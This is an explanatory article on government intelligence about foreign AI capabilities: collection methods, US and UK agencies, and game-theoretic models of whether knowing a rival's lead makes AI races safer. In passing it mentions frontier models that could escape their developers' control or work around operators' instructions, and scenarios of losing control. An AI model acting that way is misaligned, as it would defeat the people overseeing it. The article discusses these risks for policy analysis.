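# Government intelligence on foreign AI capabilities

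## What governments try to find out about foreign AI, and how

Governments gather intelligence on foreign artificial intelligence (AI) to learn how advanced other countries' systems are, what those countries will be able to build next, and how they intend to use it. Intelligence agencies have long done the same for foreign missiles and nuclear programmes. Unlike those programmes, most AI is built by private companies that sell it to the public and sometimes give it away, so much of the evidence is public. But defence ministers often most want to know what foreign laboratories have built and not disclosed. Nearly all the public evidence about this intelligence work concerns the United States and China, and most of it comes from the American side. Outsiders know little about how Russia or India does it.

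A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer creates it in a *training run*, in which thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months to adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. *Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Intelligence analysts are interested in compute because it requires chips, buildings and electricity, which are hard to hide, and because more compute has generally produced more capable models.

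After a training run, the developer decides who can use the model. If it publishes the parameters, the model is an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download, run and test. Many developers instead keep the parameters and sell access over the internet, which lets outsiders query the model but not inspect it. Outsiders cannot test an *internal model*, which the developer uses but has not released. One laboratory may have all three kinds at once, so public test scores are not enough to determine how far ahead or behind a country is.

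### What a government wants to know

A minister can ask an intelligence agency what a rival's AI systems can do today, what they will do in a year, and what the rival intends. These questions sound similar but need different evidence. Anyone who gets hold of a system can test what it does today. To judge what the rival's systems will do in a year, analysts have to forecast from its chips, its people and the pace of recent progress. Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that some of this forecasting is feasible. They cited research on "scaling laws", regularities that relate a model's performance to the compute and data used to train it, as a rough guide to systems that nobody has yet built. Evidence of intent comes from speeches, budgets, orders and private conversations, but a leader can have a change of mind that shows up in none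 of them.

It is easy to confuse how capable a country's AI is, what the country aims to achieve, and how far it trails its rivals. On 18 March 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American agencies, published its annual threat assessment. The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, reported that the office called China "the most capable competitor in this field" and judged that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. The first statement ranks China's present ability, while the second is a judgement about intent, and China could hold that aim for years without coming near it. Neither statement gives the *capability gap*, which is how far one country's best models trail another's, usually measured in months.

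Governments worry most about models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, automate AI research, or escape their developers' control. Cyberattack is the least speculative of these dangers. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes official concern that frontier models can find long-overlooked software flaws in crucial systems. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave its Mythos model to selected partners first, so that they could repair their defences before others had it. Automated research also matters because a laboratory whose models speed up its own work could make a month-old estimate of the gap useless.

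Loss of control is more disputed. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, regard it as the default outcome if developers soon build AI far beyond human ability, and they expect human extinction to follow. Many researchers think this is much too pessimistic. But if there is even a modest chance of losing control, an agency ought to ask how carefully a foreign laboratory works as well as how fast, because a model that its makers cannot control endangers every country, including the one that is ahead.

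### Two errors and two directions

A government can overestimate or underestimate its lead over a rival in AI. If it thinks the rival is a year behind when the true gap is three months, it may leave banks and power grids unprepared for an AI-assisted attack that it did not expect until next year. If it makes the opposite mistake, it may press its own developers to cut safety work to win a race that is not close. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec thinks either mistake is possible with China. He told The Cipher Brief that Chinese companies run models they have not released, so "the actual capability gap may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest."

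It is easier for a government to notice afterwards that it underestimated a rival than that it overestimated one. An underestimate tends to come to light when the rival does something nobody expected. But if a government overestimated its rival, rushed and stayed ahead, it can always attribute its lead to the rush.

Most governments want to know a great deal about other countries' AI and to reveal as little as possible about their own. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a White House directive of June 2026 ordered agencies to guard frontier models, and the data centres that run them, from foreign adversaries. Yet governments also have a stake in what their rivals believe, since a country that overestimates a rival's AI may rush to develop its own. Barnett and Scher describe a scenario in which states hold one another back by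 threatening to sabotage any project that pulls ahead. This would require laboratories secure enough to keep their models from terrorists and other private groups, but leaky enough for rival governments to follow their progress. Nobody has shown that a laboratory can maintain this balance for long.

### How agencies collect

*Open sources* are the cheapest place to start. Analysts read papers, patents, government tenders, job advertisements and news, and call the product open-source intelligence (unrelated to open-source software). For example, they can infer something about what a laboratory plans to train from a string of advertisements for engineers who can make 100,000 chips work together. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to collect such information continuously by counting research papers by country, following scores on standard tests and tracking who holds the talent, data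 and compute. They confined their proposal to information that an ordinary customer could get. The method's weakness is that companies choose what to publish. China has run a state system for monitoring foreign science for decades.

*Human sources* are people with access, such as engineers, suppliers or investors, who pass on what they know. They can report on plans and moods, which cameras can't record, but they can also lie, exaggerate or misunderstand. They may also plant equipment. *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) reported the arrest of an OpenAI software engineer. Prosecutors accuse the engineer of hiding a sophisticated recording device in an office where the company held confidential meetings, some about its dealings with government. The accusation is unproven, and the arrest does not establish that any state wanted the recordings.

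*Signals interception* means capturing communications in transit, and *cyber access* means entering a computer network to read what is stored there. An agency that intercepted a laboratory's messages to its chip supplier might learn the size of the next order. An agency inside the laboratory's network might read an internal model's test scores, which are some of the most direct evidence available about such a model. But the laboratory may find the intruder and cut off access or, worse, plant false files for the intruder to read.

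Analysts can use *satellite imagery* to watch a data centre being built, count its cooling units and measure the substation beside it, and from these estimate how many chips the site could power. They cannot tell from the images what the chips are calculating. Arms-control treaties call a state's own remote collection, by satellite and interception, *national technical means*.

*Direct testing* is the one method available for AI that was mostly unavailable for missiles. When a foreign company publishes an open-weight model, a government can download it and test it on hard problems. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the US Commerce Department, reports that its AI testing centre did this in April 2026 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. Such a test gives solid evidence about the published model, but none about anything the company has not released.

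### From a report to an estimate

In a hypothetical case, an electrician who maintains a data centre abroad tells an intelligence officer that a leading laboratory has just finished a three-month training run there on 50,000 chips. The officer sends the report home, noting that the man has been right before but that this time he heard the number from a colleague.

An analyst at headquarters then looks for evidence that would contradict the electrician's account. Satellite images show a substation and cooling equipment that could support about 70 megawatts, enough for between 40,000 and 60,000 chips of the kind the laboratory buys. If each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, ninety days of work comes to between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is consistent with the electrician's account, but also with other explanations. The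 chips may have spent those months answering customers' questions, which would look much the same in satellite images. The training run may have failed. The rival's security service may have fed the electrician his number. A colleague finds that half a year earlier the laboratory was hiring people to manage very large training runs, which makes the training explanation more likely but doesn't prove it.

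The estimate that reaches the minister might read: "The laboratory has likely trained an internal model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. We have moderate confidence in this judgement." Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, the American standard for analysts as issued in 2015, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. Confidence describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement, and analysts must keep the two out of the same sentence so that readers do not confuse them. Analysts would have low confidence in a judgement about what the model can do, because nobody has tested it and they can only infer its abilities from compute. The electrician, the images and the advertisements provide no evidence of what the foreign government plans to do with it.

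### Who does the work

In the United States, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources abroad and writes analysis based on every kind of evidence. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts signals, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency interprets satellite images. The Director of National Intelligence, whose office is the ODNI, oversees all three and is the president's principal intelligence adviser. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, Clayton has held the post since 3 August 2026.

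Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that in October the president also put Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its declared purposes include keeping America in the lead. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the Wall Street Journal. He therefore oversees estimates of China's progress while leading an effort to stay ahead of it, and a close race makes that effort look more necessary. This is a reason to watch for overestimates of China's progress, though no public evidence shows that his double role has distorted any estimate.

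The testing centre at NIST does the Commerce Department's part of the work. Its duties include assessing American and "adversary" systems, the spread of foreign models, the state of international competition, and possible backdoors in rivals' products. Most writing still calls it CAISI, for Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but its official page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The name changed after the president ordered agencies in late September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". For now the new term covers the same technologies, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, whereas researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI well beyond human ability.

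CAISI can examine American models much more thoroughly than Chinese ones. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of leading models that were still unreleased, and that developers who had signed agreements with it often provided versions with safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI can test a Chinese model only after the company releases it. Comparing an unreleased American model with a released Chinese one may therefore overstate the gap between the two countries. The NSA is now involved in testing American models too. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, describes a June 2026 order under which an NSA-led group drew up a framework for developers to give the government access to new models for up to thirty days before release.

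In Britain, MI6 gathers secret intelligence from human sources and GCHQ gathers it from signals. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the government's main office for testing frontier models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, but no regulatory powers of its own. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ as its interim director in September 2025. The leading foreign models are mostly American, and their developers let AISI test them, so some of what Britain knows about foreign AI comes from voluntary access. That access may depend on the US government. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the American framework was still unpublished in October, and that outsiders could not tell whether it stops developers from sharing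 models with foreign governments.

Governments classify most of their estimates, partly because an estimate can reveal its source. Outsiders judge the work from yearly public assessments, officials' remarks, test reports and leaks. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, says that officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the president's order. The halt was either partial or brief, because NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. The estimates that outsiders can check are a poor sample of the ones that governments make, because an accurate estimate that rests on a well-placed spy may stay secret for decades, while officials have good reason to release one that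 supports their policy.

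## The view that accurate knowledge makes both sides safer

On one view, much of the danger in an AI race comes from bad guesses about the other side, and a government with better information will take fewer needless risks. Hannas and Chang (2023) stated the premise of this view in *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum*. Both had managed the CIA's collection of published Chinese scientific material before joining the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. They told senators that nobody could say which pace of development was "too slow" or "too fast", because Washington had no way to track how quickly China was moving. They called this the *calibration problem*, in which a government must decide how fast to develop AI, and at what risk, when the answer depends partly on a rival's speed.

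Hannas and Chang were replying to Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding, who had argued in Foreign Affairs that June that China's AI was less impressive than it looked. Hannas and Chang took this to mean that the United States could safely slow down for a while. They thought the argument reasonable, but asked how long the lead would last. They argued that Chinese developers were following quickly, could do well by applying other people's advances, and could buy, copy or steal what they lacked. They added that China was funding other routes to human-level AI, some modelled on the brain, that foreign analysts had mostly ignored. Their warning about fast followers has held up best. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that has since come closest to the American leaders on some tests, did so with large language models, as the Americans do.

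Hannas and Chang wanted data so that the United States would develop AI no faster than it needed to, would know when to engage a rival that was taking risks, and could keep its intellectual property from that rival. They were not trying to make China safer, though the first two aims might benefit both countries. The third is about winning. They also thought that letting China move first was as dangerous as the safety problem itself. Someone could therefore accept everything they say about calibration and still conclude, after seeing the data, that the United States should speed up.

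### Why Washington lacked the data, and what happened to the proposed centre

Hannas and Chang blamed the lack of data partly on national pride, which led Americans to dismiss competitors who worked in another language. They also thought officials wrongly believed that somebody was already doing the job. A national commission had reported in 2013 that the intelligence agencies mostly ignored rivals' non-military research and, because they preferred classified sources, did not make proper use of public ones. Hannas and Chang said neither problem had improved. In September 2023, Hannas had been harsher in *Managing the dual challenges of Chinese technology appropriation and China's progress*, telling a House subcommittee that the existing monitoring was "worse than useless" because it let people think that measures were in place. The National Academies' *Improving the Intelligence Community's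 Leveraging of the Full Science and Technology Ecosystem* (2022) reached a similar but milder conclusion, that parts of the agencies' science and technology work were "not optimized" for the way science had changed.

Hannas and Chang estimated that the United States had fewer than 100 analysts able to study Chinese science in Chinese, against some 100,000 Chinese specialists who monitored foreign science. But *Establishing a new open-source National Science and Technology Analysis Center*, by Chhabra, Hannas and colleagues, gave the Chinese total as more than 60,000. The comparison is also uneven, because the Chinese figure covers people who follow science worldwide, while the American one covers only those who study China. China very likely does put far more people on this work, but these figures don't give a reliable ratio.

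The centre in that title was the proposed remedy. It would collect only public material and would be independent of the intelligence community, like the National Science Foundation. Chhabra and colleagues had a legal reason for keeping it separate, which was that Title 50, the part of American law that governs intelligence agencies, makes it harder for those agencies to share information with outsiders or to do "net assessment", the side-by-side comparison of foreign and American capabilities. Calibration requires that comparison, because an agency that studies only foreign capabilities cannot work out the size of a lead. Hannas told the House that a unit directly under the Director of National Intelligence would do if independence proved impossible.

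Congressional committees liked the idea but, as Hannas and Chang reported, could not agree on who would run it. The same dispute is part of the wider debate on open-source intelligence. *Open Source A Practitioner's Perspective*, an article in a CIA journal, describes one camp that would outsource the work, another that would give existing offices more money, and a third that wants a new agency.

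A related bill reached the Senate in June 2023, when Michael Bennet, Todd Young and Mark Warner proposed an Office of Global Competition Analysis. A one-page summary from Bennet's office, *The Global Technology Leadership Act* (2023), pointed out that the Pentagon compared American tanks and battleships with other countries' while nobody did the same for AI. Bill Sponsor's legislation-tracking page, *Global Technology Leadership Act*, showed no vote in either chamber by November 2024, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. There is no public sign that anyone has created the office or the centre. According to AIP's *China AI Power Report Act of 2025* (2025), House members introduced a narrower bill in November 2025 that would require the Commerce Department to report every year on China's advanced AI. The department's testing centre already does some of this work when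 it evaluates Chinese models, but it was not set up to read Chinese budgets and job advertisements on the scale that Hannas and Chang had in mind.

Even a well-funded centre might have struggled. *China's Thickening Information Fog* (2024), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes China's recent restrictions on open sources, which it treats as the usual basis for judging what Chinese leaders intend. Specialists who read the same kinds of public material also draw different conclusions. Jamestown Foundation (2025) argued that the Communist Party is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all mental work, and that it is a mistake to think Beijing cares only about practical applications. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* emphasises other lines of progress along which Chinese developers are racing.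 This disagreement matters for calibration because a rival that is six months behind poses a different problem if it is pursuing a different goal.

### A long lead gives time for testing

Hannas and Chang did not explain step by step how data would produce safety. One way is by showing a laboratory that it has time to test a model before deploying it. After training, the laboratory needs time to learn whether the model would help someone build a weapon or would work around its operators' instructions. Each month of testing uses up a month of the laboratory's lead. If the lead is longer than the tests, the laboratory can finish them and still deploy first, but it will take the time only if it knows, or at least believes, that its lead is long enough.

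Some evidence suggests that fear of rivals affects how careful developers are. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that Anthropic's safety policy in 2024 allowed the company to lower its own required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. Under such a rule, a mistaken belief about a competitor could lead directly to weaker safeguards.

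Suppose a leading country has a new model that needs four months of testing. Once the rival has caught up, it could deploy an equally good model immediately by skipping its own tests. The leader cares about safety but will not knowingly let the rival deploy first without a very good reason.

| True gap | Gap the leader believes | What the leader does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 9 months | Runs all the tests | Deploys a tested model with five months to spare |
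| 9 months | 2 months | Skips the tests | Deploys an untested model and gains nothing by it |
| 2 months | 9 months | Runs all the tests | The rival can deploy halfway through them, and nobody has prepared |
| 2 months | 2 months | Has a hard choice | Depends on what it chooses |

The second row is the best argument for better intelligence. The leader took a risk with its own population, and perhaps everyone else's, to win a race it was already winning comfortably. If it had known this, it would have tested, and the rival would have been safer too. In the third row, testing was still sensible, but the leader lost two months it could have used to prepare.

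Accurate knowledge helps the leader less when the gap is two months. The leader can run only the most important tests that fit in that time. It can test in full, accept that the rival may deploy first, and spend the time on defences. Or it can ask the rival to test as well. All of these options are better than being surprised, but none is comfortable, and a frightened leader might skip the tests.

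The closer the gap is to four months, the more accurate the estimate has to be. If an agency can say only that the gap is between six and twelve months, the leader still knows it can go ahead and test. If the agency says between three and six months, the leader doesn't know what to do, even though the range is narrower. Fairly crude intelligence may therefore be enough when a lead is long, but even excellent intelligence may not settle the question in a close race. The gap can also change during the tests. A thief who copied the new model's parameters could reduce a nine-month gap to almost nothing in a day, so Hannas and Chang's point about stolen technology matters even to a government that has measured today's gap correctly.

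### When both sides have the right figure

Now suppose that the rival also needs four months of testing, and that both governments know the true gap is nine months. The leader deploys a tested model in month four. The rival has its own model in month nine, and can deploy it then or test until month thirteen. Either way it comes second, so the wish to be first gives it no reason to skip the tests. If it had wrongly believed it was only two months behind, it might have planned to skip them and deploy while the leader was still testing. Both sides need to know the true gap to avoid taking a pointless risk.

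A two-month lead is a harder case. If both sides test, the leader deploys in month four and the rival in month six. If neither tests, the leader deploys now and the rival in month two. The leader is two months ahead either way, so neither side loses its place if both agree to test. But a rival that breaks the agreement can deploy in month two, while the leader is still testing. With accurate figures, both governments can see that an agreement is worth having, but neither gains a reason to trust the other to keep it. In some formal models of races, shared knowledge can make a close race even more dangerous.

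It also helps if each side knows what the other believes. A country that is sure it leads by nine months still has a reason to correct a rival that thinks it is only two months behind, although doing so would mean revealing something about its own progress.

### Early knowledge gives time to respond

Knowledge could also make both sides safer by giving a government time to respond to what a rival is about to deploy. For example, an agency might learn that in ten weeks a foreign laboratory plans to deploy a model that is good at finding and exploiting flaws in the software that runs power grids, and that the laboratory has done little testing. The agency's government can do several things before then.

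The government can warn the foreign government, which may not know what one of its own companies has built. A private message with technical detail might persuade the foreign government to delay the release, since its own power grid is probably just as exposed, but the detail may reveal how the agency got it. The government can also apply pressure, for example by threatening to restrict trade. This works only if it has something the other side wants, and the other side may conclude that its model is even more valuable than it had thought. A friendlier option is to offer help with safety, such as a set of tests or a method for blocking dangerous requests. This could reduce the risk for both countries, but safety methods can also make a model more useful, so the leading country might be giving away part of its lead.

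Preparing defences is the most dependable response. The government can get electricity companies to repair their software, perhaps by giving them early access to a domestic model with similar capabilities, much as Anthropic did for selected partners. This doesn't require the rival to cooperate or even to know. Unlike skipping safety tests, it also does little harm if the intelligence was wrong, because the flaws stay fixed even if the foreign model turns out to be late or weak.

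Hastings-Woodhouse wants the American government to write such responses down in advance, in as much detail as its plan for nuclear war. Her scenarios include one where China is about to reach AGI first and another where the Americans stop training because their model looks too dangerous. In the second, she recommends that they tell China they have stopped, give it evidence of the danger, verifiable if possible, and seek a treaty. A Chinese government that knew little about American AI could easily take this for a trick to slow it down. It would have more reason to believe the warning if it already had an accurate picture of the American programme, so America might benefit from being better understood.

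### Has the West overestimated China?

Hastings-Woodhouse's paper considers a scenario in which the US government has brought AGI development into a single project under its control, without taking a position on whether it should. She wants such a project to devote significant intelligence resources to finding out the true state of Chinese progress. Analysts could monitor how much electricity data centres draw from the grid, track chip smuggling, and keep lists of the most important laboratories and researchers. She would keep the analysts separate from the people building AGI, who would have a motive to exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster.

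Hastings-Woodhouse mainly worries that people running an AI project will accept dangers they would otherwise refuse if they believe the race is close, as some scientists who worked on the wartime atomic bomb later thought they had done. She adds that Western observers have historically overestimated Chinese AI, but she offers only one episode as evidence. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment" and American technology shares fell sharply. She replies that observers could have predicted the model's performance from existing trends, and that people still dispute how much it cost to train.

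Her source on the trends is an essay by Dario Amodei, who may well be right but is not neutral, because he heads Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek. The panic is also evidence of what investors and journalists believed, not what intelligence agencies believed. People do not usually panic when a rival does what they expected, so the episode fits better with observers having underrated Chinese laboratories before the release and overrated them afterward.

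Later figures make a general claim of overestimation harder to defend. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports an analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence that put the best Chinese models 3 per cent behind the best American ones in October 2026, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The analysis rests on a single test suite, LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model, and only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese. The scores also don't show how many months behind the Chinese models were. Still, *Red Lines* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, counted at least seven Chinese developers whose systems had formidable abilities. A government that had assumed it always overrated China might have been slow to notice this.

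Hannas and Chang thought that pride made Americans underestimate China, while Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that alarm makes them overestimate it. They want the same remedy, and the case for it holds whichever of them is right, provided that estimates are often wrong by enough to change what a government does.

### What leaders would have to do with the knowledge

Accurate estimates make countries safer only if leaders choose safety once they feel secure, and some may prefer a longer lead. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) advised Congress to fund AI companies at a pace consistent with "U.S. AGI leadership" and to give AI projects the highest priority in defence supply. At the time, many experts thought that America was comfortably ahead. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes both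 countries as racing on while voicing concern about the dangers. Neither case is conclusive, because a government that sees its lead shrinking does not feel secure, and nobody has yet seen what a government would do with a long lead that it trusted.

The lead must also be long enough for the safety work, which may take much more than four months. Barnett and Scher agree that a strategy built on an American lead requires measuring that lead, but they reject the strategy as too dangerous. They think it could take decades of research before anyone can confidently build AI far beyond human ability. If so, it hardly matters whether the lead is two months or nine. The view that accurate knowledge brings safety is therefore most convincing for dangers that a laboratory can find and fix within a few months, such as a model that gives too much help with cyberattacks.

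Leaders have to believe the estimate too, and they will often have a choice of figures. The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026) reports that China spends about one-eighth as much as America on AI when counting the capital spending of large technology firms, but about one-quarter as much when counting all AI spending. The larger figure comes from researchers affiliated with a Chinese think tank, who published it soon after the Communist Party's newspaper had called for more public confidence in Chinese AI. Both figures may be accurate, and an American official can cite the larger one to argue for a bigger budget or the smaller one to argue for more time for testing.

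Finally, leaders have to be able to act on what they know. In the United States, private companies decide how long to test most models, and each company worries about its nearest competitor, foreign or domestic. If the country leads China by nine months but one American laboratory leads another by two weeks, an accurate estimate of the Chinese gap gives neither laboratory a reason to slow down. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a single government project could set one rule on when to pause without fear that a less careful company would gain from it. Without such a project, the government would need the power to require testing by every domestic developer, or enough influence to persuade them all to do it.

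## The view that knowledge can make a race more dangerous

When a country leads its rival by only two months, accurate information can frighten both governments into skipping safety tests. Several researchers have used formal models to ask whether rivals in such a race would be safer if they knew less about each other. The modellers simplify the players and choose many of the numbers for convenience, so the resulting percentages are not forecasts. The models are useful because they show what someone must assume to conclude that ignorance is safer.

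### How a narrow lead reduces safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s. Otherwise, it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

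Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins safely, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader would like to take every precaution, but the more careful it is, the easier it is to overtake. If it chooses safety s, the team behind it, the laggard, can do one of two things:

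- It can let the leader win. This is worth (1 − e)s, the value of a rival's safe win multiplied by the probability that the win is safe.
- It can overtake by being less careful than the leader, by slightly more than D. Its own AI is then safe with a probability of about s − D, so overtaking is worth about s − D.

The laggard overtakes if s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader therefore chooses the highest level of safety that does not tempt the laggard to overtake. That level is s = min(1, D/e), where 1 is complete safety.

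| Enmity (e) | Leader's advantage (D) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |

When both teams have high enmity, a narrow lead is very dangerous and a wide one is fairly safe. Halving enmity doubles the leader's safety at the same narrow lead, because the laggard now benefits if the leader wins safely and has more to lose from a disaster.

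D is the ratio of the leader's advantage to the most that a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. If full precautions take four months, a two-month lead is D = 0.5 and a nine-month lead is D = 2.25. With the nine-month lead, the leader can be completely safe however hostile the teams are. Armstrong and colleagues' model therefore supports the argument that a country with a long lead is safer if it knows it has one. The model also implies that with a two-month lead and e = 1, two well-informed teams face a 50 per cent chance of disaster.

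### Three levels of knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues compared this race, where capabilities are public, with two others. In the private version, each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. In the no-information version, teams know neither. In all three, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is high, ability matters more than corner-cutting, because the differences in capability between teams tend to be larger than anything a team could gain by dropping its precautions.

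For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

With no information, each team has an even chance of winning and cannot tell whether it needs to cut corners. If a team is slightly less careful, it gains a small chance of overtaking the other, but it makes a disaster more likely in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at a safety level of s = µ/(2e), which is complete safety in three of the four rows.

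A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is low, since it is probably behind. But the stronger team still wins, so the winner will have taken risks only if both teams are weak. Public information makes any close race dangerous, even one between two very capable teams. As µ rises, the chance that both teams are weak falls as 1/µ², while the chance that they are close falls only as 1/µ, so public information looks worse in the rows where µ is 2.

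Armstrong and colleagues state in their abstract that the danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. In their detailed results, ignorance is safest in every row of the table, but public information is safer than private when e is 0.5 and µ is 1. A government cannot choose complete ignorance, however. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to it, because nobody knew how hard AI would be or which methods would work, but a laboratory that can test its own models today knows far more. A government deciding whether to spy or to disclose is therefore choosing between private and public information, and which is safer depends on the kind of race.

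### When a small lead may not decide the race

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped this assumption for a race between two states. They kept capability, safety and enmity, but allowed for luck. If a state's performance k is its capability minus its safety, then state 1 wins with probability

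exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)].

Here m is the race's *decisiveness*, or how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If m is 0, each state is equally likely to win. A state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1, 77 per cent if m is 6, and 98 per cent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the better performer's chance of winning approaches 1 and the leader's safety approaches min(1, D/e), as in the earlier model.

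More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state is more tempted to give up safety when doing so is likely to change who wins. If m is close to 0, both states take every precaution, whatever they know about each other.

Disclosure has two opposing effects in this model. If states learn that they are far apart, they compete less, because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader has little to fear. If they learn that they are close, both cut back on safety. Whether disclosure helps on average depends on how often states turn out to be close and on how sharply they react when they are.

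In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, enmity is 0.9 and capabilities range from 0 to 1.44. Public information is safer than private information when m is below 6, and more dangerous when m is above 6. In a close race with public information, both states know that a small cut in safety could decide the result. As m falls, that cut helps much less, and both states quickly become more careful. With private information, much of the danger comes from weak states that cut corners because they fear they are behind. Their incentives change more slowly as m falls, so secrecy becomes more dangerous than public information once m is below 6.

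The threshold of 6 applies only to that example. The spread of capabilities matters too, as Armstrong and colleagues' formulas show for the extreme case where the better performer always wins. At an enmity of 0.9, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Range of capability (µ) | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 58% | 56% |
| 1.44 | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 30% | 38% |

In the main example, public information is more dangerous once m passes 6, but the difference disappears as m becomes extremely large. A condition printed in the article would put the dividing line for extremely decisive races at a µ of about 2.8 instead of 1.44, but this does not fit the formulas and may be a misprint.

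Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases. They describe the space race after Sputnik as a close, high-risk race with public information. They contrast it with South Africa's secret nuclear programme, which did not set off a race because rivals did not know how advanced it was. For a wide gap between rivals, they contrast the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, where open information discourages most laggards from racing, with the missile race of the 1950s, where the United States wrongly thought it was behind. These cases don't test the model, because Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them to illustrate it. South Africa's rivals also had many reasons not to race besides its secrecy.

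### When a laggard gambles

A country that learns it is far behind a rival may take more risks. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe studied this problem in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where states must decide whether to use a new technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the country that is behind is not very capable, that country holds back unless it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the country that is behind is fairly capable, it may risk deploying the technology at once.

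A simplified version of the choice shows why both conditions matter. Suppose that if the laggard waits, the leader will win safely, which is worth 1 − e to the laggard, where e is its enmity. If the laggard deploys early, it wins with probability p and causes a disaster with probability d; otherwise, the leader still wins safely. Deploying early is better for the laggard if pe > d(1 − e). If p is 0.3 and d is 0.2, the laggard deploys early when its enmity is above 0.4. If it is further behind, with p at 0.05 and d still at 0.2, it deploys early only when its enmity is above 0.8.

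A capable and very hostile laggard therefore becomes less dangerous if it catches up, since it no longer needs to gamble. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite, that two teams are most dangerous when level. In their model, the leader can always prevent the gamble by cutting its own safety until overtaking is no longer worthwhile, and a team that loses never causes a disaster. Neither assumption necessarily holds in reality. A country six months behind could deploy an untested model tomorrow, and the leader may not be able to respond in time.

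Disclosure may lead a laggard to give up if it learns it is hopelessly behind, or to race hard if it learns it is nearly level. If it learns that it is losing but still has a chance, it may take a risk it would have avoided had it thought the race was close. An agency might prompt such a gamble by telling its government exactly how far behind the country is.

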